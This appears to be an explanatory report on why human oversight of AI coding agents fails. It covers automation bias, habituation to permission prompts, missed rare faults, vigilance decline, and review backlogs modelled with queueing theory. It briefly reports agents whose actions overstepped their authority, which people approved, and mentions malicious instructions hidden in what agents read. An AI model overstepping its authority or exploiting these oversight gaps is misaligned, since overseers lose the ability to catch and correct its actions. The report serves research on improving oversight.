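*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. When the person was better than the AI, the combination tended to do better than the person alone, but when the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. Today's models would beat the human participants on more of these tasks than the older AI systems tested, so by this pattern losses should now be more common.

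People accept wrong advice and also reject correct advice, often in the same experiment. Urging reviewers to be more suspicious leads them to accept fewer faulty items but reject more sound ones, unless it also helps them tell the two apart. That tradeoff can still be worthwhile if missed faults are very harmful.

### What changes with an agent

In the flight experiments, the correct answer was always on the screen, but an agent's reviewer may have to read several hundred lines of code to find it. People are more likely to defer as an answer becomes harder to verify, according to the medical education review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. If that holds for agents' work, the experiments may understate how often reviewers accept wrong answers.

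Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the older research to agents. They point out that users must do their own work while supervising an agent that produces plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can follow. This resembles the divided attention that Parasuraman and Manzey linked to complacency. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that long use of agents wears down the skills people need to supervise them. Theirs is a position paper based on existing studies, with no new measurements.

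Developers cope by using shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues draw two from Dhanorkar's interviews. Developers treat the agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and they assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Both shortcuts are reasonable most of the time. But a passing test works much like the silent aid in the flight simulator, because the developer sees no alarm and stops checking the code, including parts the test doesn't cover.

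### Warnings and training

Skitka tested several remedies on 144 more students, who did the flight task alone or in pairs. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid. In training, some students were told they could check the instructions against the map and gauges, and others were told they must. A third group also learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them.

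The "Verify" prompt made no difference. Nor did a second crew member, although the co-pilots also had a page of multiplication problems to do, so their attention was divided. Students told that they must verify followed an average of 3.31 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those told that they could, which was not a statistically significant difference. Teaching students about the errors themselves did reduce the average, to 2.59, but that was still more than 40% of the wrong instructions.

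None of the remedies reduced errors of omission. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same split in the published version of the study. One plausible reason is that trained students treat each instruction from the aid as a cue to check it, but get no cue when the aid misses an event. A team that trains its developers to question an AI reviewer's comments should therefore not expect them to get better at finding what the AI reviewer overlooked.

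The Pakistani physicians' 20-hour course did not fully protect them from accepting wrong answers either. Everyone in the trial had taken it, so we don't know whether they would have done worse without it.

A permanent warning that a machine can make mistakes is weak because it applies equally to every answer. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested more specific warnings in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, along with a traffic-light colour and a score for each recommendation, averaged from three other language models.

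The physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The result is promising, but the interval is wide and the trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic lights. The lights also depend on the other models detecting the error. The models could detect errors that researchers had planted in one model's advice, but a mistake that all four models make might well get a green light.

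Ethical Psychology (2026) summarises a review of 74 studies that lists further ways to reduce automation bias, including making users accountable for their decisions, changing where the advice appears on the screen, and giving information instead of a recommendation. In the shop, an AI reviewer that gave only information would write "this function no longer checks who owns the invoice" and leave out "safe to merge".

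### Explanations

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether showing people a machine's reasons helps them spot the bad ones. The 623 participants had no medical background. Each judged whether 12 photographs of skin showed melanoma or a harmless mole, with help from an AI that was right on 10 of the 12. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and confidence level, while others also saw an explanation written by a language model.

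The written explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When it was right, seeing its answer alone raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, and seeing the answer with the explanation raised it by 13.4. When it was wrong, the answer alone lowered accuracy by 14.6 points, and the answer with the explanation lowered it by 21.1.

Because the AI was right most of the time, the written explanations still produced the larger average improvement, 7.7 points compared with 4.8. The explanations are therefore useful for getting as many correct diagnoses as possible from this AI, but they fail when the person's job is to catch its errors.

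The 153 primary care physicians in a second experiment used the explanations better and largely resisted the wrong ones. A physician can compare an explanation with what they already know. For a less experienced user, Xu writes in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence". Even the physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own.

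Other medical studies have mixed results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised 76 dermatologists' average accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7%, but while 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that showing physicians a model's chain of reasoning did not reduce the harm from its biased answers. Its statistical uncertainty is very large, so the size of the effect is unclear.

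An explanation is probably most useful when the reviewer can test it without trusting the agent. If an agent writes that a change is safe because no other part of the program uses the old function, the reviewer can search the code for the function's name. The reviewer has no similar way to check a claim that the change "follows best practice".

### Experience

Very experienced readers were the least affected by wrong advice in both radiology studies, and Columbia DBMI reports that medical students deferred to wrong advice more than practising physicians did. In aviation, however, Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission. Experience of the work makes people better at recognising a wrong answer, but long experience of a reliable machine may lead them to stop checking.

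Expertise may also protect people only within their own field. Mitchell and colleagues note that experts over-rely on AI when a task lies slightly outside their field, such as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. Not knowing a language well is a common reason to use an agent.

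## How repeated approvals wear down attention

A developer who has approved 60 harmless commands from an agent may approve the 61st without reading it. Psychologists call this habituation, a weakening response to a repeated request or warning. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how often people catch a dangerous command among routine ones.

### One dangerous command

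Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous commands, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of them. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well early and late, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise.

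The fall in the refusal rate from 17% to 5% is what habituation would produce, but it accounts for few of the approvals. If testers had refused at the early rate throughout, about 179 would have refused, only 36 more than did. Even early in a session, about 83% approved the dangerous command. Some may already have had a habit of approving from their ordinary work. Others may not have understood the command, or may have assumed that nothing in a test could do harm.

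Anthropic doesn't say whether it timed the swap at random, or how many testers had already seen 50 prompts. If the timing wasn't random, the late group may have included more people who clicked quickly from the start. Some of the fall would then be due to their existing habits rather than the number of prompts they had seen.

The test environment probably made people less careful. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes earlier laboratory studies of browser security warnings that suggest this effect. In one study, 53% of the 57 participants clicked through a warning while logging in to a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. In another, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Developers protecting their own code might therefore refuse more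 often than Anthropic's testers did. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The 13.6% figure is good evidence that people often approve dangerous commands, but a poor estimate of how often a particular team would.

Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the experiment to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and that case is stronger if people answer prompts badly. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that "confirmation fatigue is real", but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

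*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. People had explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's authority. This is some outside evidence that people approve things they shouldn't, but it doesn't show that repetition is the reason.

### What a 97% approval rate means

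Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic says this suggests that many users click by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention. Suppose one command in 500 is dangerous. A user who reads every prompt and refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.8% of prompts, and so look more careless than the average user. The 3% of prompts that people refuse may also be mostly harmless commands they didn't want at that moment. Measuring attention requires knowing which requests were dangerous and how people responded to them, and the experiment provides this information.

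Users' settings are clearer evidence that they find the prompts a burden. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules are very broad. A rule that allows any Python program, for instance, allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them to another computer. About 62% of users had switched prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off.

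These users chose not to see the prompts, rather than seeing them and failing to read them. Some may have had a good reason, such as running the agent in a sandbox where it could not damage anything valuable. Anthropic's figures don't separate these users from those who were tired of clicking.

Smaller studies suggest that people approve many prompts without reading them carefully. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 people how they usually handled permission prompts before testing a new permission system on them. Only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had approved everything automatically, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

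In 31 reports, including some of those 80, the prompt didn't contain enough information for a sensible decision. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code setup.py contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show just the raw command on a single line. People may stop reading these prompts closely because they have noticed, correctly, that reading them doesn't help much. In that case, more attention wouldn't solve the problem unless the prompts also improved.

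Software designers can make the problem worse by treating every click as a considered choice. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. If a tool learns from its user's past clicks which commands to stop asking about, it could permanently allow commands that the user approved without paying attention one afternoon.

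### Reviewers of agents' pull requests

A pull request is supposed to get a more careful reading than a permission prompt, which takes a second to answer. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs that this reading also becomes less careful with repetition. The study covered 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least 10 agent pull requests on public GitHub projects during the first seven months of 2025. It put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths.

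| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The approval rates look low because more than half of the reviews contained comments but no verdict. The table also compares the two extremes, and approval rose less between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. The approval rate rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and did not change for 20%.

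Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. The obvious alternative is that the agents improved. The companies behind the study's four main agents all updated them during 2025, and reviewers who approve more often because the code is better are doing their job properly.

Some of Yu and colleagues' evidence fits both explanations. Over the same months, approval of agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% to 41.7%, while approval of people's pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. Reviewers had therefore not become more lenient about everything, but the same pattern would appear if agents had improved and people had not. Agents' changes stayed about the same typical size, which makes it less likely that later ones were easier to review, but they could have improved without getting shorter.

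Yu and colleagues found that approval followed the number of reviews a person had done more closely than it followed the date. The effect of experience was positive for 65% of the reviewers they could analyse, while the effect of the date was positive for only 46%. If better agents were the whole explanation, approval should depend on the date, and at any given time someone who started reviewing in June should be about as approving as someone who started in January.

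This supports habituation, but not decisively. Each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate in someone with only 17 reviews, the median. Some reviewers may also have launched the agent themselves and learned to give it better instructions, in which case the code they reviewed would have improved with their experience, regardless of the date.

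The 22% drop in comments on particular lines is also ambiguous. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had rationally come to trust agents would have approved more while inspecting the code just as closely. But the number of comments is a poor measure of inspection, because reviewers mostly comment when they find something to fix, so better code would get fewer comments from an equally careful reader. The median delay before a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this includes the time a pull request spent waiting for someone to open it, so it doesn't settle the question either.

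Habituation probably explains some of the rise in approval, but how much is unclear because Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. Anthropic's experiment avoided this problem by using commands known to be dangerous, but its setting was more artificial.

### More review and more lenient review

Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent pull requests that no person had reviewed fell after mid-2025, and they note that this seems to go against the idea that repeated approvals wear down attention.

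Both trends can be real, because Agarwal and colleagues measured whether anybody reviewed a change, whereas Yu and colleagues measured how reviewers went about it. For example, a project that used to merge half of its agents' changes unreviewed could start having one developer review them all. Its unreviewed share would fall to zero, but that developer might then face 20 pull requests a week and become more lenient each month. The first trend could therefore help cause the second if the number of reviewers doesn't grow with the number of reviews.

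The two studies also cover different periods. Yu and colleagues' data ends at about the time unreviewed work began to fall. Nobody has shown whether individual reviewers kept getting more lenient as the number of reviews rose.

### Browser warnings

Browser warnings are the closest older equivalent of permission prompts because they also interrupt people and require a click to continue. Akhawe and Felt recorded more than 25 million of these warnings during ordinary browsing in Firefox and Chrome in 2013.

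People heeded some browser warnings much more than others. The share they clicked through ranged from 7.2% for Firefox's warnings about malware (harmful software) to 70.2% for Chrome's warnings that it could not establish a secure connection with the right website.

One likely reason is that the malware warnings were nearly always right, while many of the connection warnings had an innocent cause, such as a badly configured server. Someone who clicked through several connection warnings without harm correctly learned that they were often false alarms. Repetition may also have mattered. Firefox saved a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the same warning on every visit, and Firefox users clicked through only 33.0% of connection warnings. Akhawe and Felt suggest fatigue as one possible cause of the gap between the browsers.

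Chrome's higher click-through rate may also reflect how often it repeats warnings. Akhawe and Felt imagine a person who leaves one suspicious site but visits another nine times. In Chrome, this person sees 10 warnings and clicks through nine, or 90%. Firefox remembers the exception after the first visit, so the same person sees only two warnings and clicks through one, or 50%. Approval rates for agents can be skewed in the same way. When a user permanently allows a safe command, its easy approvals are no longer counted, so the approval rate can fall even if the user reviews everything else as before.

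Technical skill didn't seem to protect people. Linux users, who tend to know more about computers, clicked through 18.2% of Firefox's malware warnings, compared with 7.1% for Windows users. Linux has less malware, which may explain that difference, but Linux users also clicked through more phishing warnings, and Linux offers no extra protection against phishing (websites that trick people into giving away passwords). Developers may similarly feel confident enough to approve a command that a novice would question.

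### Repeated alerts in clinics

Hospitals and clinics have studied "alert fatigue" for years, because their record systems constantly show doctors reminders and warnings. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. If fatigue comes from overload, clinicians should accept fewer alerts when they get many at once, or many that are uninformative. If it comes from habituation, which Ancker and colleagues call desensitisation, clinicians should accept a new alert often at first and then less often over time.

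The data fit the overload explanation better. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per patient visit. For example, if clinicians with three reminders per visit accepted 20% of them, similar clinicians with four would accept about 14%, and those with five about 10%. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. Seeing more patients in a year made no difference.

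Responses to new reminders did not generally decline. Of the six reminders that Ancker and colleagues could follow, only one had a response rate that started high and then dropped. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and many patients seen later in the season had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to rule out habituation, and Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

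As with permission prompts, a low acceptance rate doesn't prove that clinicians were careless, because they are right to override many alerts. The study is also observational, so clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways. But it suggests that 50 prompts about different decisions may do less harm than the same prompt repeated 50 times. The finding could also apply to long documents that an automated tool has filled with comments. A developer who gets the same five comments from an AI reviewer after every revision may well overlook a new sixth comment.

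### Rare faults

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for targets in images somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

This affects anyone who reviews an agent's work, because faults become rarer as agents improve. If the same rates applied to 1,000 changes, a reviewer would miss 35 of 500 faults when half of the changes were faulty, and three of 10 when 1% were. Improving the agent still prevents far more harm than the reviewer's lapses let through. But the reviewer catches a smaller share of the faults, which matters most if the few that remain are the serious ones.

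The effect may be much larger for very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal items. They spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A command that would delete a live database is probably also a very rare target.

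One explanation is that people get used to answering "nothing here" and respond too fast. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asked 20 young adults to find a tool, such as a hammer, among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Half of them could press a key to correct their previous answer. This group missed 4% of common tools and 10% of rare ones, compared with 10% and 31% for the group without the key. People had often seen the tool but realised it only just after answering.

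The same thing could easily happen with a permission prompt, where a developer may recognise a dangerous command a moment after approving it. A correction key would then help only if the software waits before running the command.

Even people who examine images slowly seem to miss a higher percentage of targets when targets are rare. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the effect would extend to radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, because their own participants took less than three seconds per picture. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) later tested radiologists in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*. They slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, and six radiologists later read all 100 in a single session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work,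 when cancer was rare, than in the session, when it was common. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* adds that airport screeners are susceptible too, and that attempts to reduce the effect have mostly had little success.

Reviewers may therefore miss rare faults in long documents as well as in prompts, although none of these people were reading code. A reviewer can look at a faulty line for a full minute and still miss the fault if the previous 200 changes were fine.

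### Long periods of watching

Attention also declines with time. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers missed more and more signs of submarines as their watches went on, even though they were well trained and highly motivated. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem with a clock-like device. Its pointer occasionally made a double step, which people had to report. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Later studies found that at least half of the eventual decline usually happens in the first 15 minutes.

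Researchers still disagree about why people miss more signals over time. In many experiments, people could tell signals from other events as well as before but became less willing to report them. A tired code reviewer affected this way would still notice odd lines but query fewer of them. In other experiments, people got worse at telling the difference. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, discuss a third possibility, that people stop looking at the screen or start thinking about something else. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes the same explanation for missed rare targets.

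Mackworth's results apply best to a person watching an agent's log live, because a dangerous step may scroll past in seconds with nothing to mark it as important. They apply less well to a permission prompt, which stays on the screen until someone answers it. A long pull request falls in between. Reading it takes sustained attention, but the reviewer sets the pace and can reread earlier lines, and people miss fewer signals when the signals stay visible longer.

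Mackworth also tested ways to keep people alert. Klein and Feltmate report that a half-hour break, a telephone interruption, or feedback on their performance reduced the decline or removed it. Urging people to pay special attention had no effect. Similarly, Fleck and Mitroff warned everyone that tools would be rare and told them not to answer automatically, but those who couldn't correct their answers still missed 31% of the rare tools.

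## Working out how much work reviewers can read

Even a tireless reviewer can read only so much in a day. An organisation can estimate how much from the number of changes that arrive, how long a careful review takes and how much time its reviewers have.

Suppose the online shop now runs many agents, and six developers review their pull requests. Each developer has three hours a day for reviewing, which gives the team 1,080 minutes. A careful review takes 20 minutes on average, so the team can review 54 of the 90 changes the agents submit each day.

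Utilisation is the share of the reviewers' available time that the arriving work takes up. Here it is (90 × 20) ÷ 1,080, or 167%. Above 100%, work arrives faster than people can read it. The shop's backlog grows by 36 changes a day, reaching 180 after a five-day week and 720 after four weeks. If the team clears the queue every day, reviewers can spend only 12 minutes on each change.

It is easy to be too optimistic about these inputs. A developer who works eight hours a day cannot spend all eight reviewing, and one who also instructs agents has even less time for it. Repeat reviews also add to the load. If half of the shop's changes go back for correction and the second review takes 10 minutes, the average change needs 25 minutes of review and the team can finish only 43 a day.

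The best way to measure minutes per review is to time people as they carefully read a sample of changes. Software logs mostly record elapsed time, which includes lunch, meetings and waiting for an answer. The logs are more useful for the other inputs. According to GitHub's *Add review cycles and time to adoption phases in the usage API* (2026), organisations can now get the median time before a pull request's first review and the median number of reviews it receives. However, both figures cover only merged pull requests, so 720 changes stuck in a queue would not affect them. A team should therefore also count its open pull requests and check the age of the oldest.

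### Waiting times below full capacity

Work can wait a long time for review even when a team has enough time to read all of it. Two results from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, help predict these waits.

The simpler one is Little's law, which John Little proved in a 1961 paper. When a system is keeping up with its work, the average number of items in it equals the average arrival rate multiplied by the average time each item spends there. If 45 changes arrive each day and 135 are open on average, a change takes an average of three days to get through. The law holds even if changes arrive irregularly, and it holds for any order of review. It does not apply in this form to the shop's growing backlog, which has no stable average.

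The other result shows how waiting depends on utilisation. For a single reviewer, the mean wait before a review starts is

service time × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)

where the service time is the average length of a review and ρ is utilisation. With 20-minute reviews and 80% utilisation, the wait is 20 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 80 minutes. At 90% it is 180 minutes, and at 95% it is 380. The wait grows so fast because a reviewer cannot save up idle time. If nothing arrives for an hour on Monday, that hour is no help when five changes arrive together on Tuesday, and a busier reviewer has fewer gaps in which to catch up.

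The formula assumes that changes arrive independently and at random around a steady average, that the reviewer takes them in order, and that review times vary a lot, with many short reviews and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). If every review took exactly 20 minutes, the waits would be half as long. The waits would be longer if a few enormous changes made review times even more variable, or if agents ran overnight and delivered everything at nine in the morning.

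Sharing a queue makes a large difference. The table compares one reviewer with a personal queue to six reviewers who each take the next change from a shared queue. The last column uses a formula that Agner Krarup Erlang developed for telephone exchanges, with the same assumptions about arrivals and review times.

| Utilisation | Changes arriving per day, whole team | Mean wait, separate queues | Mean wait, one shared queue |
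|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 43 | 80 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 90% | 49 | 180 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 95% | 51 | 380 minutes | 58 minutes |
| 99% | 53 | 1,980 minutes | 324 minutes |

With separate queues, one developer can have ten changes waiting while a colleague has none. A shared queue avoids this only if everyone can review everything. If just one of the six understands the payment code, payment changes wait in a separate queue, with the longer waits shown in the third column.

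These are minutes of reviewing time. For someone who reviews for three hours a day, 380 minutes is more than two working days.

The shop should therefore plan for fewer than 54 changes a day. At 45 a day, utilisation is 83% and the average wait in a shared queue is about 12 minutes. The slack also covers an absence, since if one of the six reviewers is ill, the other five can review exactly 45. At 51 a day, the same absence would add six changes to the unread backlog every day.

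Neither waiting-time formula applies at 167% utilisation, because the queue keeps growing and the wait never settles to an average. The single-reviewer formula gives a meaningless wait of minus 50 minutes.

### Working faster under pressure

The calculation so far treats review time as fixed, but people work faster when work piles up. *Impact of Workload on Service Time and Patient Safety* (Diwas KC and Christian Terwiesch, 2009) measured this in hospitals. When the load on staff who moved patients around the hospital rose by 20%, each trip took 30 seconds less. In heart and chest surgery, a 10% higher load was associated with a two-day shorter stay.

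Some of that speed may be harmless, as when a hospital sends home a patient who was ready to leave. But KC and Terwiesch also found that after long periods of high load, which they called overwork, patients stayed longer again. A 10% increase in overwork was associated with a 2% increase in the likelihood of death. The study was observational, so something else about the busy periods may explain part of this. Still, a team that gets through a bad week by working faster may not be able to keep up that pace for months.

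A small radiology experiment comes closer to reading code. In *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors*, Sokolovskaya, Shinde and colleagues (2015) had five radiologists read scans at their normal speed and then about twice as fast. They made major misses in 6 of 60 cases at normal speed and 16 of 60 at the faster speed. Four of the five did worse when they hurried. With only five participants, the size of the effect is very uncertain, and reading scans differs from reviewing pull requests, but developers who cut their reading time by 40% would probably miss more too.

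Hurrying can be better than leaving changes unread. Suppose a careful 20-minute review catches 80% of faulty changes. If the shop reviews 54 of the 90 changes at random and releases the other 36 unread, it catches 80% of 60%, or 48%, of the faulty ones. Reading all 90 for 12 minutes each is better if the hurried reviews catch more than 48%. Reviewing 54 carefully and holding back the rest stops more faults than either, but it may delay urgent repairs.

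### How a backlog becomes unreviewed output

An agent that asks permission to run a command usually stops until someone answers, so one agent can't build up a long queue of prompts. But an agent that opens a pull request can start on the next task without waiting for a review, and it can open hundreds if the software doesn't limit it.

The shop's reviewers can carefully read at most 54 changes a day. The other 36 can stay in the queue, get a hurried review, go into use unread, or be abandoned. Reordering the queue doesn't change the reviewers' daily limit. Reviewing the newest changes first would shorten their wait but leave older ones waiting indefinitely.

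Waiting gets harder to tolerate as the queue grows. If the reviewers take changes in order, one that arrives after four weeks has 720 ahead of it and waits more than 13 working days. By then other changes may have altered the same files, so somebody has to update it and review it again. Meanwhile a manager wants the feature. The easiest ways out are to approve the change after a glance, which makes the review nominal, or to let developers merge without approval, which leaves the output unreviewed. This can happen without the shop ever deciding to review less, if it sets no limit on what the agents can submit.

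Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" as a failure of systems with several agents. In the shop this failure is visible from the first day, because open changes rise by 36 while the number of completed reviews stays the same.

### What the industry data shows

Most figures on review load inside companies come from firms that sell tools for measuring or managing developers' work. These firms can see private projects that academic researchers rarely see, but they benefit if customers think review has problems.

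Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), cited earlier for the rise in unreviewed merges, also shows how review changed over two years as teams used AI more.

| Measure | Change from lowest to highest AI use |
|---|---|
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16.2% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% |
| Pull requests a developer works on per day | +67.4% |
| Median wait for a first review | +156.6% |
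| Average time in review | +199.6% |
| Median time in review | +441.5% |

If developers merge 16.2% more pull requests and each is 51.3% larger, as in the first two rows, reviewers have about 76% more changed lines to read. If reading time grows in proportion, reviewers who were at 60% utilisation would now be at about 105%. A team could therefore become overloaded without merging many more pull requests, and might not notice if it counted only pull requests.

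The figures for waiting time are harder to interpret because Faros gives only relative changes. A 156.6% rise could be from 10 minutes to about 26 minutes, or from 10 hours to about 26 hours. Other things may also have changed at these companies over the two years. Agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests, counting only cases where the agent acted without a person starting the process, so the Faros report is mostly about developers who write code with AI and submit it themselves.

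LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) separates the two kinds of work, using 8.1 million pull requests from about 4,800 teams. Its times are 75th percentiles, so three-quarters of the values were lower.

| Kind of pull request | Median size (lines) | Wait for a reviewer, 75th percentile | Review time, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened by an agent | 89 | 1,055 minutes | 382 minutes |
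| Written by a person with AI help | 96 | 496 minutes | 194 minutes |
| Written without AI | 26 | 201 minutes | 252 minutes |

The review times run until the merge and include pauses, so a team can't use them as its minutes per review. They also give mixed evidence on whether people rush AI work. LinearB's web page for the report advertises that AI pull requests "are reviewed 2x faster once picked up", but in the report, reviews of agents' requests took longer than reviews of work without AI. Reviews of AI-assisted work were about 23% faster, even though the changes were much larger. That could mean hurried reading, and one engineering leader in LinearB's survey complained of code reaching production "without proper review (rubber stamping)".

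The long wait for agents' requests probably has more to do with reviewers' priorities than with their total load. Reviewers seem to leave these requests until last. If they took requests in order, even a full queue would delay everyone's work about equally. LinearB suggests that agents' requests often have no clear owner to push for a review, and that teams give agents low-priority jobs.

Developers merged 32.7% of agents' requests within 30 days, compared with 84.4% of those from people. At those rates, a team needs about 306 requests from agents to get 100 merged changes, but only 118 from people. If reviewers read every request before rejecting it, agents' requests require about 2.6 times as many reviews. If reviewers ignore most of the requests they reject, they have less to read, but the agents' work is wasted. LinearB's monthly data on merges runs only to September 2025, and today's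 agents may do considerably better.

In public projects, by contrast, Agarwal and colleagues found that merged pull requests went through several times faster when they came from agents. Using agents therefore does not necessarily create a slow queue, though some of this work may move quickly only because it gets little independent review.

The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share rose from 25% in October 2024 and that developers review the AI-written code. A higher share doesn't by itself mean more reading, because reviewers' load depends on the total amount of code.

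At the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, AI made 91.3% of code changes as of September 2026, according to *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Yet only 11.9% of merge requests (pull requests) were fully autonomous, meaning that a person gave fewer than three rounds of instructions. For the other 88.1%, people set the direction, made repeated corrections or rewrote important parts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise found that AI was automating some parts of AI research while people remained involved.

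The 88.1% measures help with producing the code, so it doesn't show how many changes needed a reviewer. A fully autonomous change may still wait for someone to read it. But steering agents takes time, often from the same people who do the reviewing.

One developer can also now submit a lot of work in a day. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had language models estimate how long the merged work of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex project would have taken without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the days on which someone contributed produced more than 24 hours' worth of work, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the contributors would have built less or built it differently. Even so, a colleague may not be able to review one of those days' output in an afternoon.

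### Bringing the load under control

The shop can hire or assign more reviewers. Reading all 90 changes takes 1,800 minutes a day, which requires ten reviewers with no slack, or twelve at 83% utilisation. Doubling the team is expensive, and new reviewers take time to learn the code. Having the original six review for six hours a day would in theory give the same capacity as twelve reviewers, but attention declines during long periods of reading, and they would have little time for other work.

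Faros says adding reviewers treats the symptom, and recommends improving the code before it reaches them. Better code reduces repeat reviews, but it can't solve the shop's problem alone. The 1,800 minutes of review work include only one 20-minute review of each change, so the team would be overloaded even if no change came back.

Making the output smaller helps if it reduces the total amount to read. Suppose a 20-minute review consists of five minutes to understand the task and 15 to read the code. If the agents solve the same tasks with half as much code, a review takes 12.5 minutes and the team can finish 86 a day. If they instead split each change in two, reviewing both parts takes 25 minutes, because the reviewer has to understand the task twice. Small changes still have advantages, such as being easier to undo.

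A limit on unfinished work controls the queue directly. The shop could allow no more than 54 open changes, counting those sent back to an agent for correction. By Little's law, if the team finishes 54 changes a day, the average change takes at most a day. When the queue is full, the software pauses the agents or keeps new work out until a reviewer finishes a change.

A limit on open changes adapts to bad days better than a daily quota does, because submissions slow down as soon as reviews do. With a quota of 45 and two reviewers away, the team can finish only 36, so the backlog grows by nine a day. Very large changes are still a problem for the limit, since 54 of them could take a week to read. Counting estimated minutes of review instead of pull requests would solve that.

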